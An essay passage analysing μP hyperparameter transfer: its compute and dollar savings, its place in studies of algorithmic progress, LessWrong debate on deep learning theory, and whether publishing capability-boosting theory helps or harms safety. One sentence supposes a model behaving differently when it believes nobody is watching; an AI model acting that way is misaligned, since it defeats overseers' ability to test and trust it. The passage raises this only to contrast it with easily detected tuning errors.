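For the GPT-3 target, a modest fit might test seven learning rates on models with 40, 125, 350 and 760 million parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Testing one rate at all four sizes takes 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the whole sweep takes 6.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 5% of the final run's compute. With μP, the developer could test the same seven rates on the 40-million-parameter proxy alone, using 4 billion tokens per trial. This would take 0.06% of the final run's compute, so the saving is about 5% of that run.

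Microsoft and OpenAI instead searched over six settings and used 6.5%, slightly more than this fit would have taken. When each trial takes less compute, developers can end up running more trials instead of using less compute overall. The extra trials may still improve the model, since fitting the learning rate gives no information about the other five settings. In the Shanghai comparison, the two methods took about the same compute, and the fitted learning rate produced better models.

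Published laws complicate the comparison further, because other developers can use them for free. StepFun spent almost a million chip-hours on its law, which would cost between $1.5 million and $3 million at $1.50 to $3 an hour. If the law suits another developer's model, μP saves no tuning compute, and if it doesn't, the developer has to fit a new law or accept a worse model. StepFun found that two older formulas gave losses nearly 1% above the best. A gap of that size wastes somewhat less than a fifth of the compute according to the Cerebras and GPT-3 scaling laws, although differences in learning-rate schedules probably exaggerated the gap.

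### Failed runs

Dey and colleagues also mention the compute lost in restarting large runs that become unstable, but they don't say how often this happens. The average saving would be the reduction in the chance of failure multiplied by the compute that a failure wastes. If μP lowered the chance by ten percentage points and each failure wasted half a run, it would save 5% of a run's compute on average. A failure usually wastes less than half a run, because developers save copies of the model during training and can restart from a recent one.

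No published figures can replace these invented ones. Nobody has tested whether μP would have stopped Meta's largest OPT model and Microsoft's Phi4-mini-Flash from diverging, and some runs of the μTransfer version of GPT-3 also failed. Avoiding a failure could be valuable to a developer with one chance at a large run, but the saving is too uncertain to add to the total.

### How much of a laboratory's compute is tuning?

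Final training runs use a small part of the compute that AI companies spend on research and development, so the rest could include plenty of room for savings on tuning. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Compute spending on R&D | Period | Final runs of released models | Tuning, if it costs 6.5% of those runs |
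|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% | 0.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% | 1.5% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | 0.8% |

The last column shows the GPT-3 test's ratio applied to each company, whether or not that company used μP. The shares for final runs are also uncertain. For example, Denain and Wu estimate that training Hailuo 02, one of MiniMax's most expensive models, probably cost between $5 million and $51 million.

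The remaining 77% to 90% goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never release. In its estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI does not count preparatory "derisking runs" as final runs. Tuning therefore falls into the remainder, but none of the companies reports it separately.

The percentages in the last column may understate tuning's share of spending. Small models leave much of a chip idle, which is why *Tensor Programs V* measures its searches in FLOP rather than hours. If proxies use chips a third as efficiently as the final run, tuning takes between 2% and 4% of R&D spending. However, many small trials can run on separate chips that would be of little use for one large run.

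A larger saving could come from ordinary experiments. A fair comparison of two architectures requires tuning both, and with μP a researcher can tune each once, on a small model. If a tenth of OpenAI's spending outside final runs went on repeated tuning, that would be 9% of its R&D compute, almost as much as all its final runs, and μP could in principle remove most of it. The tenth is a guess, and nobody has published the real share. This possible saving on tuning is the main reason estimates based on final runs could be too low.

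### Studies of algorithmic progress

Economists and computer scientists have estimated how much the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance has fallen over time, but their studies don't measure the effect of hyperparameter transfer. Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of published language models and estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That total presumably includes any gains from better hyperparameter settings in the sampled models, but the estimate doesn't separate them from other improvements, and μTransfer arrived only near the end of the period.

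Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes by changing one component of a small Transformer at a time and measuring the extra compute needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions, position encodings, normalization, learning-rate schedules and optimizers, but not hyperparameter transfer. Their procedure would also have hidden the effect of transfer, because they tuned the learning rate for every family of models and fitted a curve from model size to learning rate. Each family therefore already had the kind of settings that transfer is meant to supply.

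Their models would also have been too small to show it. The Transformers in their scaling experiments had widths from 32 to 256, and a μP user would normally tune at 256. The trouble with standard parametrization appears at larger widths. Gundlach and colleagues note more generally that some algorithmic gains look modest in small experiments and grow with compute. They attribute 88% of the progress in their reconstruction, on a logarithmic scale, to two such changes. One was the move to Transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The other was a better balance between model size and training data.

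Their reconstruction reaches a factor of 3,360, which is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. They suggest that data selection, tokenizers, errors in their exponents or many small innovations could explain the gap. μP could be one of those small innovations, but there is no reason to attribute much of the gap to it. Improvements also overlap. In their experiments, multiplying the separate gains predicted a factor of 21.7, but the combined changes gave only 7.9. The gains from μP probably overlap with others too, because QK-Norm and some optimizers already provide part of the same benefit.

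Poor tuning can also distort these measurements. Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with plain SGD at batch sizes above 128, and acknowledge that better hyperparameters might shrink some of the gaps they report. Some of the gain credited to a new algorithm could therefore come from knowing how to tune it.

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved 2.83-fold per year, and Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives about 2.1-fold. At those rates, putting 20% more compute into a final training run is equivalent to two to three months of ordinary algorithmic progress. If μP accounted for all of the GPT-3 model's improvement, the gain would be equivalent to five to seven months, though either gain would occur only once.

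### Millions of dollars?

Chickering (2025), in *The Spectral Maximal Update Parameterization in Theory and Practice*, wrote that for large training runs a correct implementation "could save millions of dollars in compute". The guide gives no calculation, but Denain and Wu's method of converting FLOP into dollars offers a way to test the claim. They divide the FLOP by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly price. For Nvidia's H800 chip, they assume a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, of which pretraining uses 15% to 35%, and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. At the middle of both ranges, a dollar buys about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, though the true figure could be about twice or half that.

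| Item | FLOP | Cost at these prices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 test, final run | 1.2 × 10²² | $30,000 |
| GPT-3 test, the 467 trials at full size | 1.3 × 10²³ | $330,000 |
| phi-3-small, final run | 2.0 × 10²³ | $500,000 |
| Kakao, sweeps that μP made unnecessary | 2.4 × 10²³ | $600,000 |

None of these amounts reaches a million dollars, although the GPT-3 runs would have cost more on the slower chips of 2021. Microsoft can't have saved millions in training compute on phi-3-small, because the whole final run would cost about half a million dollars. Kakao's saving could reach $1.3 million with unfavourable prices and chip use, but only if the company would otherwise have run the larger sweeps. A 5% saving is worth a million dollars if the final run costs $20 million. A run at that price uses about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times the compute of Kakao's run as estimated by the 6 × N × D rule.

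The claim is plausible for the largest laboratories. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $480 million, so saving even 1% would save almost $5 million. The table gives the range of savings for a single model as a share of its final run's compute.

| What the developer would otherwise do | Net saving from μP | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the 467 trials at full size | 1,080% | the developer would pay for 10.9 extra runs |
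| Copy published settings | −6.5% to about 80% | at the low end μP deserves no credit for the better GPT-3 model, and at the high end all of it |
| Fit a trend to small models | 0 to 20% | at the low end both sweeps take the same compute, and at the high end Kakao's estimate is right |

The last row is the best guide to what μP saves a competent developer now. The row above it better fits the period just after 2022, when there were fewer published laws and many teams copied GPT-3's settings. That row's upper end is very unlikely, given how little Cerebras gained in a closer comparison. Neither row includes avoided failures or savings on everyday experiments.

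The total saved across the industry depends mostly on developers that don't disclose their methods. Kakao's model and phi-3-small, for example, are both documented as using μP. Training the two would cost about $3 million at these prices, and a fifth of that is $600,000. If OpenAI used μP for all its final runs in 2024, the same fifth would be worth up to $96 million for that year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. Even if all of it went to research and development, and final runs took the same share as in 2024, a fifth would be just below $1 billion. Chickering mentions rumours that several of the largest laboratories use μP, but these are too weak a basis for choosing between the figures.

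## What have safety researchers made of the case?

Safety researchers have written very little about μP. The only direct comment appears to be two discussions on LessWrong, a forum where many of them post, in October 2022 and April 2026. In both, μP came up as an example in an argument about deep learning theory. There is much more writing on whether theory in general makes AI safer or only more capable, but hardly any of it mentions μP.

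Safety researchers may have been silent on the case partly because they expect little from deep learning theory and so see little reason to study its by-products. According to *Quick Paper Review*, one of the April 2026 posts, independent safety researchers outside three or four groups gave up long ago on a theory that would explain deep learning.

### The posts of April 2026

A position paper prompted the discussion. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of the training process is emerging, and propose to call it learning mechanics. The theory would predict coarse quantities for a typical training run, such as the loss, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. The paper cites μP as an example of progress in understanding hyperparameters.

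LawrenceC, a LessWrong user, reviewed the paper and found its case that such a theory exists stronger than its case that the theory is useful. In *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC wrote that most of this research has explained facts that experimenters already knew, with hyperparameter scaling the notable exception. Even there, LawrenceC doubted that the theory was needed, because engineers could find the same rules by experiment or derive them from a toy model. The fitted laws and short derivations largely support that doubt, though they came after μP.

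LawrenceC also reported that deep learning engineers had not found academic theories of this kind useful for language models. If that includes μP, the claim conflicts with published accounts from Microsoft, Cerebras and Kakao of training language models with it.

The more important objection for safety is that learning mechanics is not meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit a model. Simon and colleagues accept a limit of this kind. They compare their theory to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its answers, to biology. μP, for example, sets how fast each layer learns regardless of what it learns, so a developer would apply the same scaling rule to a model trained on medical textbooks and to one trained on instructions for fraud.

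In the comments, one reader defended deep learning theory by arguing that sophisticated mathematics had failed to connect with the most advanced models, which suggests that the explanation for their abilities lies in the training data rather than the learning process. LawrenceC replied that a well-known 2016 experiment had already shown the importance of data, because it found that networks can memorize random labels, from which they cannot learn anything that generalizes.

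LawrenceC then pointed to a simpler line of research that had arguably achieved more. Small models of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, led to sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into parts that people can interpret. LawrenceC says, without giving a source, that at least one leading laboratory uses variants of these autoencoders in production. The comparison is still a fair challenge, because the work on toy models produced a tool with a direct use in interpretability and needed far less mathematics than Tensor Programs.

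A few days later LawrenceC partly took the criticism back in a post that the news aggregator Pulse Augur lists as *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. A comment under a related post, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, describes LawrenceC as "(slightly) more positive". LawrenceC had thought of μP as the achievement of one exceptionally gifted person, then learned how much it owed to earlier Google Brain studies of signals in random networks. LawrenceC decided that a tradition in which people build on each other's results and experiments confirm the predictions deserved more credit, and now suggests mean-field theory and Tensor Programs to mathematically minded newcomers who ask what to study. LawrenceC still doubts that theory can explain why large networks generalize or which features they learn.

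Experiments have confirmed μP's prediction that the best learning rate stays roughly constant across widths, but they give less support to the theory's explanation. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, point out that the scaling rules depend on strong assumptions about how a layer's inputs line up with its weights and updates. A wrong explanation matters less to an engineer, who can use any rule that works, than to a safety researcher, who would want to rely on the explanation in situations that nobody can test beforehand.

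The comments on the second post address μP's relevance to safety most directly. A reader who had looked up μP wrote that it only keeps activations at a stable size and seemed unlikely to lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety. LawrenceC agreed that μP by itself has no bearing on safety, except slightly, in that it discourages people from using the NTK as a toy model, which few were probably doing anyway. μP had come up in the post because it was the main practical success of deep learning theory, perhaps the only one, and so was evidence against the view that theory never produces anything useful. LawrenceC added that the lack of other successes supports that view.

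μP is evidence about the prospects of theory, but fairly weak evidence for safety purposes. One success is little indication of how often a field succeeds. Mistakes in choosing a learning rate are also quick to detect, because a bad choice leads to a higher loss within a single training run. It is much harder to test whether a model would behave differently if it believed nobody was watching, and theorists who succeed with the first kind of problem may not succeed with the second.

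### An earlier warning

The 2022 discussion contains the only argument in the record that μP could make safety research harder. The discussion began with a summary of Dan Roberts and Sho Yaida's book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, which the summary's author thought could help with interpretability. The book gives an approximate formula for the function that a finite-width network has learned by the end of training. The formula starts from the NTK limit and adds a correction, proportional to the ratio of depth to width, that describes feature learning.

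For GPT-3, this ratio is about 0.008. If the constants involved are close to 1, the first correction is around 0.8%, and the terms the formula leaves out are of the order of the ratio squared, or 0.006%. The approach is attractive because theorists can estimate how wrong their formula is.

A commenter who works on AI safety objected that this was a poor way to scale networks. The commenter argued that developers of very large models would avoid anything close to the kernel regime, and that μP lets infinitely wide networks learn features. The formula is also most accurate where a network learns the fewest features, but feature learning is what worries safety researchers. The commenter did not consider it progress to make a system more predictable by severely limiting its ability to learn.

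Yaida and Roberts replied that μP might be better for every task and still be "more problematic from a safety/interpretability perspective". They described μP networks as strongly coupled, a term from physics. Under μP, the change in features during training does not shrink as the network gets wider, so there is no small parameter to expand in, and a formula with one correction term no longer works. If they were right, a method that improves models also moves them outside the range where the book's mathematics applies.

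They also denied that their approach describes only crippled networks. Making a network deeper relative to its width increases feature learning but also makes the gradients vary more between random seeds. An intermediate ratio should therefore be best, and they calculated that it falls in the range where the formula holds. In *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, Yaida (2022) later derived a family of scaling rules between the NTK one and μP. Under all of them, a network can keep learning features if its depth grows in the right proportion to its width. This does not contradict Yang and Hu's uniqueness result, which holds for a fixed number of layers.

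The warning has since lost some of its force. Atanasov and colleagues note that their group has characterized the μP limit with dynamical mean-field theory, which follows averages over a network's units during training. The limit can therefore be analyzed, though not with the book's type of formula. Neither method seems to have produced a prediction about a large language model that a safety researcher could act on, so it isn't clear that developers who adopted μP gave up anything of practical value. Safety researchers also have little influence over the choice, because companies will build networks that learn more features if those perform better. A theory of other networks would then be of limited use.

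### What the theorists hope for

Greg Yang states a safety aim for his work in one sentence on a copy of his homepage from his time at xAI. He writes that he ultimately wants a "Theory of Everything" for large-scale deep learning that would show how best to scale networks and provide an understanding of them robust enough to "guide safety and alignment efforts". The page presents μP as practical progress on the first goal. It names no result for the second, and none of the papers it summarizes is about safety.

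When he presented the tuning method to physicists, he gave other reasons for caring about it. In his slides for a talk on *Tensor Programs V*, he compared large models with the Manhattan Project and the space program, called their training "a modern space race" between corporations and nation-states, and noted that a single run can cost more than $10 million. Because trial and error is so expensive, theorists have a great deal of leverage. He also predicted that these networks could significantly reshape everyone's lives within years, but the slides do not mention safety.

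The slides contain an argument that someone with a safety aim could use. According to the slides, deep learning theory is full of explanations that predict nothing, and the high stakes of large training runs will eliminate them. On this view, a correct account of wide networks must imply that hyperparameters transfer, so any account based on the NTK must be wrong. This commercially useful test would then also help safety researchers, who need true theories, find out which ones are true. But in Google DeepMind's experiments, learning rates transferred well under several parametrizations, so passing the test does not show that a theory correctly describes what happens inside a network.

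Yang also writes on his homepage that he had finished most of the basic μTransfer experiments before he started writing the second Tensor Programs paper. By then, his motive for completing the second, third and fourth papers was to lay the groundwork for the fifth, which presents the tuning method. The fourth appeared in 2020, so Yang had promising results about a year or more before the public presentation in late 2021. The capability gain was therefore the purpose of at least three of the papers, rather than an accidental result of pure theory.

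Simon and colleagues give a fuller argument for safety, although it concerns deep learning theory in general. They expect that some regulation of powerful AI will be necessary, and think it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. A theory that identified the relevant variables and mechanisms could help with reliability, oversight and control. It could also support mechanistic interpretability. In *Quick Paper Review*'s summary, the theory might make that field's assumptions precise or explain how the mechanisms it studies arise during training.

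Elsewhere in their introduction, they list scientific, practical and safety-related reasons for wanting a theory. They put hyperparameter transfer from small to large models under the practical reasons, along with faster training and better performance for the same compute. Supporters of the theory thus classify μP much as LawrenceC does, as a demonstration that theory can be useful, with the safety benefits still to come.

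The optimistic researchers are also not independent of each other. Jamie Simon, the position paper's first author, wrote the short derivation of μP with Yang and Jeremy Bernstein. Simon's co-authors on the position paper include Arthur Jacot, who introduced the NTK, and several researchers who have published on μP. They are among those who know the subject best, but they also have a professional stake in it.

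Simon's employer, Imbue, supports the research for another reason. Its *Learning mechanics* says that more predictable engineering will make deep learning systems easier to build openly and harder to monopolize. People who fear that a few companies will control AI would see that as a safety benefit, while those who fear that too many groups will be able to build dangerous systems would see it as a drawback.

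### Possible uses in safety work

Whatever its inventors hoped, μP could have uses in safety work that few people have discussed. Four are specific enough to examine.

The first runs the transfer backwards. A developer whose large model keeps diverging can work out which settings would make a small model behave the same way, and look for the cause there. Suppose the large model has a width of 8,192 and uses SP with an Adam learning rate of 0.001 in every layer. To imitate it at width 256, the developer keeps 0.001 for the embeddings, raises the rate for the hidden and output layers 32-fold to 0.032, and multiplies the initial output weights by √32 (about 5.7). At the same depth, each training step takes roughly a thousandth of the compute. *Tensor Programs V* reports using this method to reproduce the instability of large Transformers in small ones.

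Maximal-update parametrization is a good tool for diagnosing divergence in training, but divergence isn't a safety problem. It wastes money, but a model that has diverged is useless and therefore harmless. The method would matter for safety if it could also reproduce a large model's dangerous behaviour in a small one. That seems unlikely, because Ghosh and colleagues found that the learning shared across widths mostly concerned easy examples. A dangerous ability that appears only in large models presumably belongs to the part of learning that grows with width, which a narrow model lacks whatever its settings.

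EleutherAI argues that small μP models give better forecasts of large ones, but μP improves forecasts of the loss, which is a poor guide to particular abilities. In the GPT-3 test, the μTransfer model had a lower loss than the re-run but did worse on LAMBADA with several examples in the prompt, so someone judging by perfect forecasts of both losses would have picked the wrong model to win on that test.

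Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make a more general version of this point in *You Are What You Eat*, without discussing μP. Two networks can perform equally well on their training data and still compute their answers in essentially different ways, so they may behave differently on new inputs. The researchers conclude that standard testing can't provide enough assurance for widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. A safety researcher learns even less from a loss forecast than from a standard test, because the forecast reduces all of a model's behaviour to a single number.

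The case for studying narrow networks in place of wide ones is stronger. If networks of different widths learn similar features under μP, an interpretability researcher could study a small model and expect the findings to hold for a large one. Atanasov and colleagues found that the outputs of networks of different widths agree, which is much better evidence of similarity than equal losses would be. But networks that agree on ordinary test examples may still differ on the unusual inputs that matter most for safety, and networks with similar outputs may work differently inside. Larger models also usually differ in depth, data and training length, and the theory covers only width.

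μP could also serve as an experimental control. Suppose a researcher trains models of five widths to see whether some undesirable behaviour becomes more common as models grow. If all five use SP with the same learning rate, the larger ones are tuned worse, and the trend mixes the effect of size with that of bad tuning. Under μP, most of the second effect disappears. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a 2026 response to Simon and colleagues, makes a related argument about research in general. If theorists can separate hyperparameters cleanly from the rest of training, they have probably found the right basic quantities for describing it. The benefit to a study of undesirable behaviour would be real, but a company comparing two architectures would get the same benefit.

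No published safety study seems to depend on any of these uses. All but the first could help a safety researcher, but only the interpretability use has much chance of helping safety more than capability, since companies can train and sell a network without knowing how it works inside.

### Should anyone have held it back?

Safety researchers have argued for years about research that helps with both safety and capabilities. They did not have μP in mind, so the conclusions about μP here are inferred from their arguments.

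Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of essays on how to choose research projects, takes the strictest position. It advises safety researchers to avoid advancing capabilities as a side effect of their work. By that rule, a safety researcher should not have worked on μTransfer, because its main result was a capability benefit and its safety benefit is still hypothetical. Someone who discovered the method by accident would have had a reason not to publish it.

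The rule has two weaknesses as a guide to this case. It applies to people who choose projects for the sake of safety, while μP came from a company that wanted to train large models well. Microsoft would have published the same paper even if every safety researcher had followed the rule. The rule also requires foresight, which in this case only an insider could have had in time. A reader of the first Tensor Programs paper, about random networks and Gaussian processes, could hardly have guessed that the series would lead to a tuning method for GPT-3. Yang could have guessed by the time he wrote the second paper, because he had already run the experiments.

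Critics of the rule reply that it would harm safety research more than it would slow AI down. Their examples are robustness and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. Both make models more useful, but critics argue that a researcher who avoided all such work would give up realistic approaches to safety and delay adoption only slightly. Defenders answer that plenty of topics in robustness, monitoring and alignment improve safety without this side effect, so researchers need not give up much.

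The critics are probably right that holding back a single method causes little delay. At the top of the realistic range of savings, μP provides a one-time gain equal to two or three months of ordinary algorithmic progress. But their argument weighs that delay against a loss to safety, and there is hardly any such loss with μP, which was never a leading approach to making models safe. Their argument is a good defence of safety methods that also improve models, but it gives no positive reason to publish a method whose main effect is to improve them.

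Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, works on singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics general enough to apply to neural networks, and has been unusually open about its risks. In a forum comment, he grants that a better theory could help capabilities, for example by letting developers improve the rate at which models get better with scale. He still favours the research because he thinks people already know enough to build artificial general intelligence but not enough to align it.

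He gave the reasoning at greater length in a podcast interview of May 2024, Filan, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Progress in capabilities, he said, has so far required "essentially no theory", while experiments have not done a great deal for alignment. He admitted to great uncertainty about the trade-off and said that he and his collaborators prioritize directions where it looks favourable. He would reconsider if capabilities stalled for lack of theory while experimental work on alignment was succeeding. Filan, the interviewer, suggested a way to organize the possibilities, and Murfet agreed with it:

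| | Capabilities advance without theory | Capabilities need theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment needs theory** | pursue theory | weigh the two effects |
| **Alignment advances without theory** | weigh the two effects | avoid theory |

μP provides some evidence about the columns. Theory did contribute to capabilities, so "essentially no theory" was a slight exaggeration even in May 2024, a month after Microsoft reported using μP for phi-3-small. But engineers soon had workable substitutes, and the improvement was modest, which suggests that capabilities would have advanced without the theory. About the rows μP provides no evidence, because nobody has used it to solve an alignment problem.

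The case therefore supports only half of Murfet's argument. It suggests that publishing theory of this kind does limited harm, but leaves open whether it does any good. His argument also requires that alignment can use the particular theory, and someone could accept that alignment needs theory but still think Tensor Programs is the wrong one. Murfet says that singular learning theory, his own field, is not yet a theory of deep learning and may face fundamental obstacles. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, a LessWrong series, argues that existing learning theory makes the wrong assumptions and takes the wrong limits, and that a useful replacement will probably build on singular learning theory.

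Both sides of this debate compare AI with steam engines. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, recalls that engineers needed a scientific understanding of steam engines to prevent disasters, and argues that AI needs the same. Murfet uses this history to illustrate the risk, since thermodynamics wasn't necessary for building the first engines but later made more powerful ones possible. μP fits Murfet's use of the comparison better because it does more for efficiency than for safety.

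Withholding the result would also have kept μP from the developers of smaller models and left it with two of the companies best placed to build the largest ones. Microsoft and OpenAI would have had the method whether or not they published it. Cerebras, YuLan-Mini's developers and university researchers learned of it from the papers.

Withholding only the fifth paper would have hidden less than it might seem, because Yang and Hu had already published the rule for SGD in 2020. Another group could have worked out the rest from there, although none appears to have done so in the year or so before Microsoft and OpenAI presented μTransfer. A theorist who published the mathematics but withheld its application could have expected at most to lengthen that gap, and nobody knows by how much.
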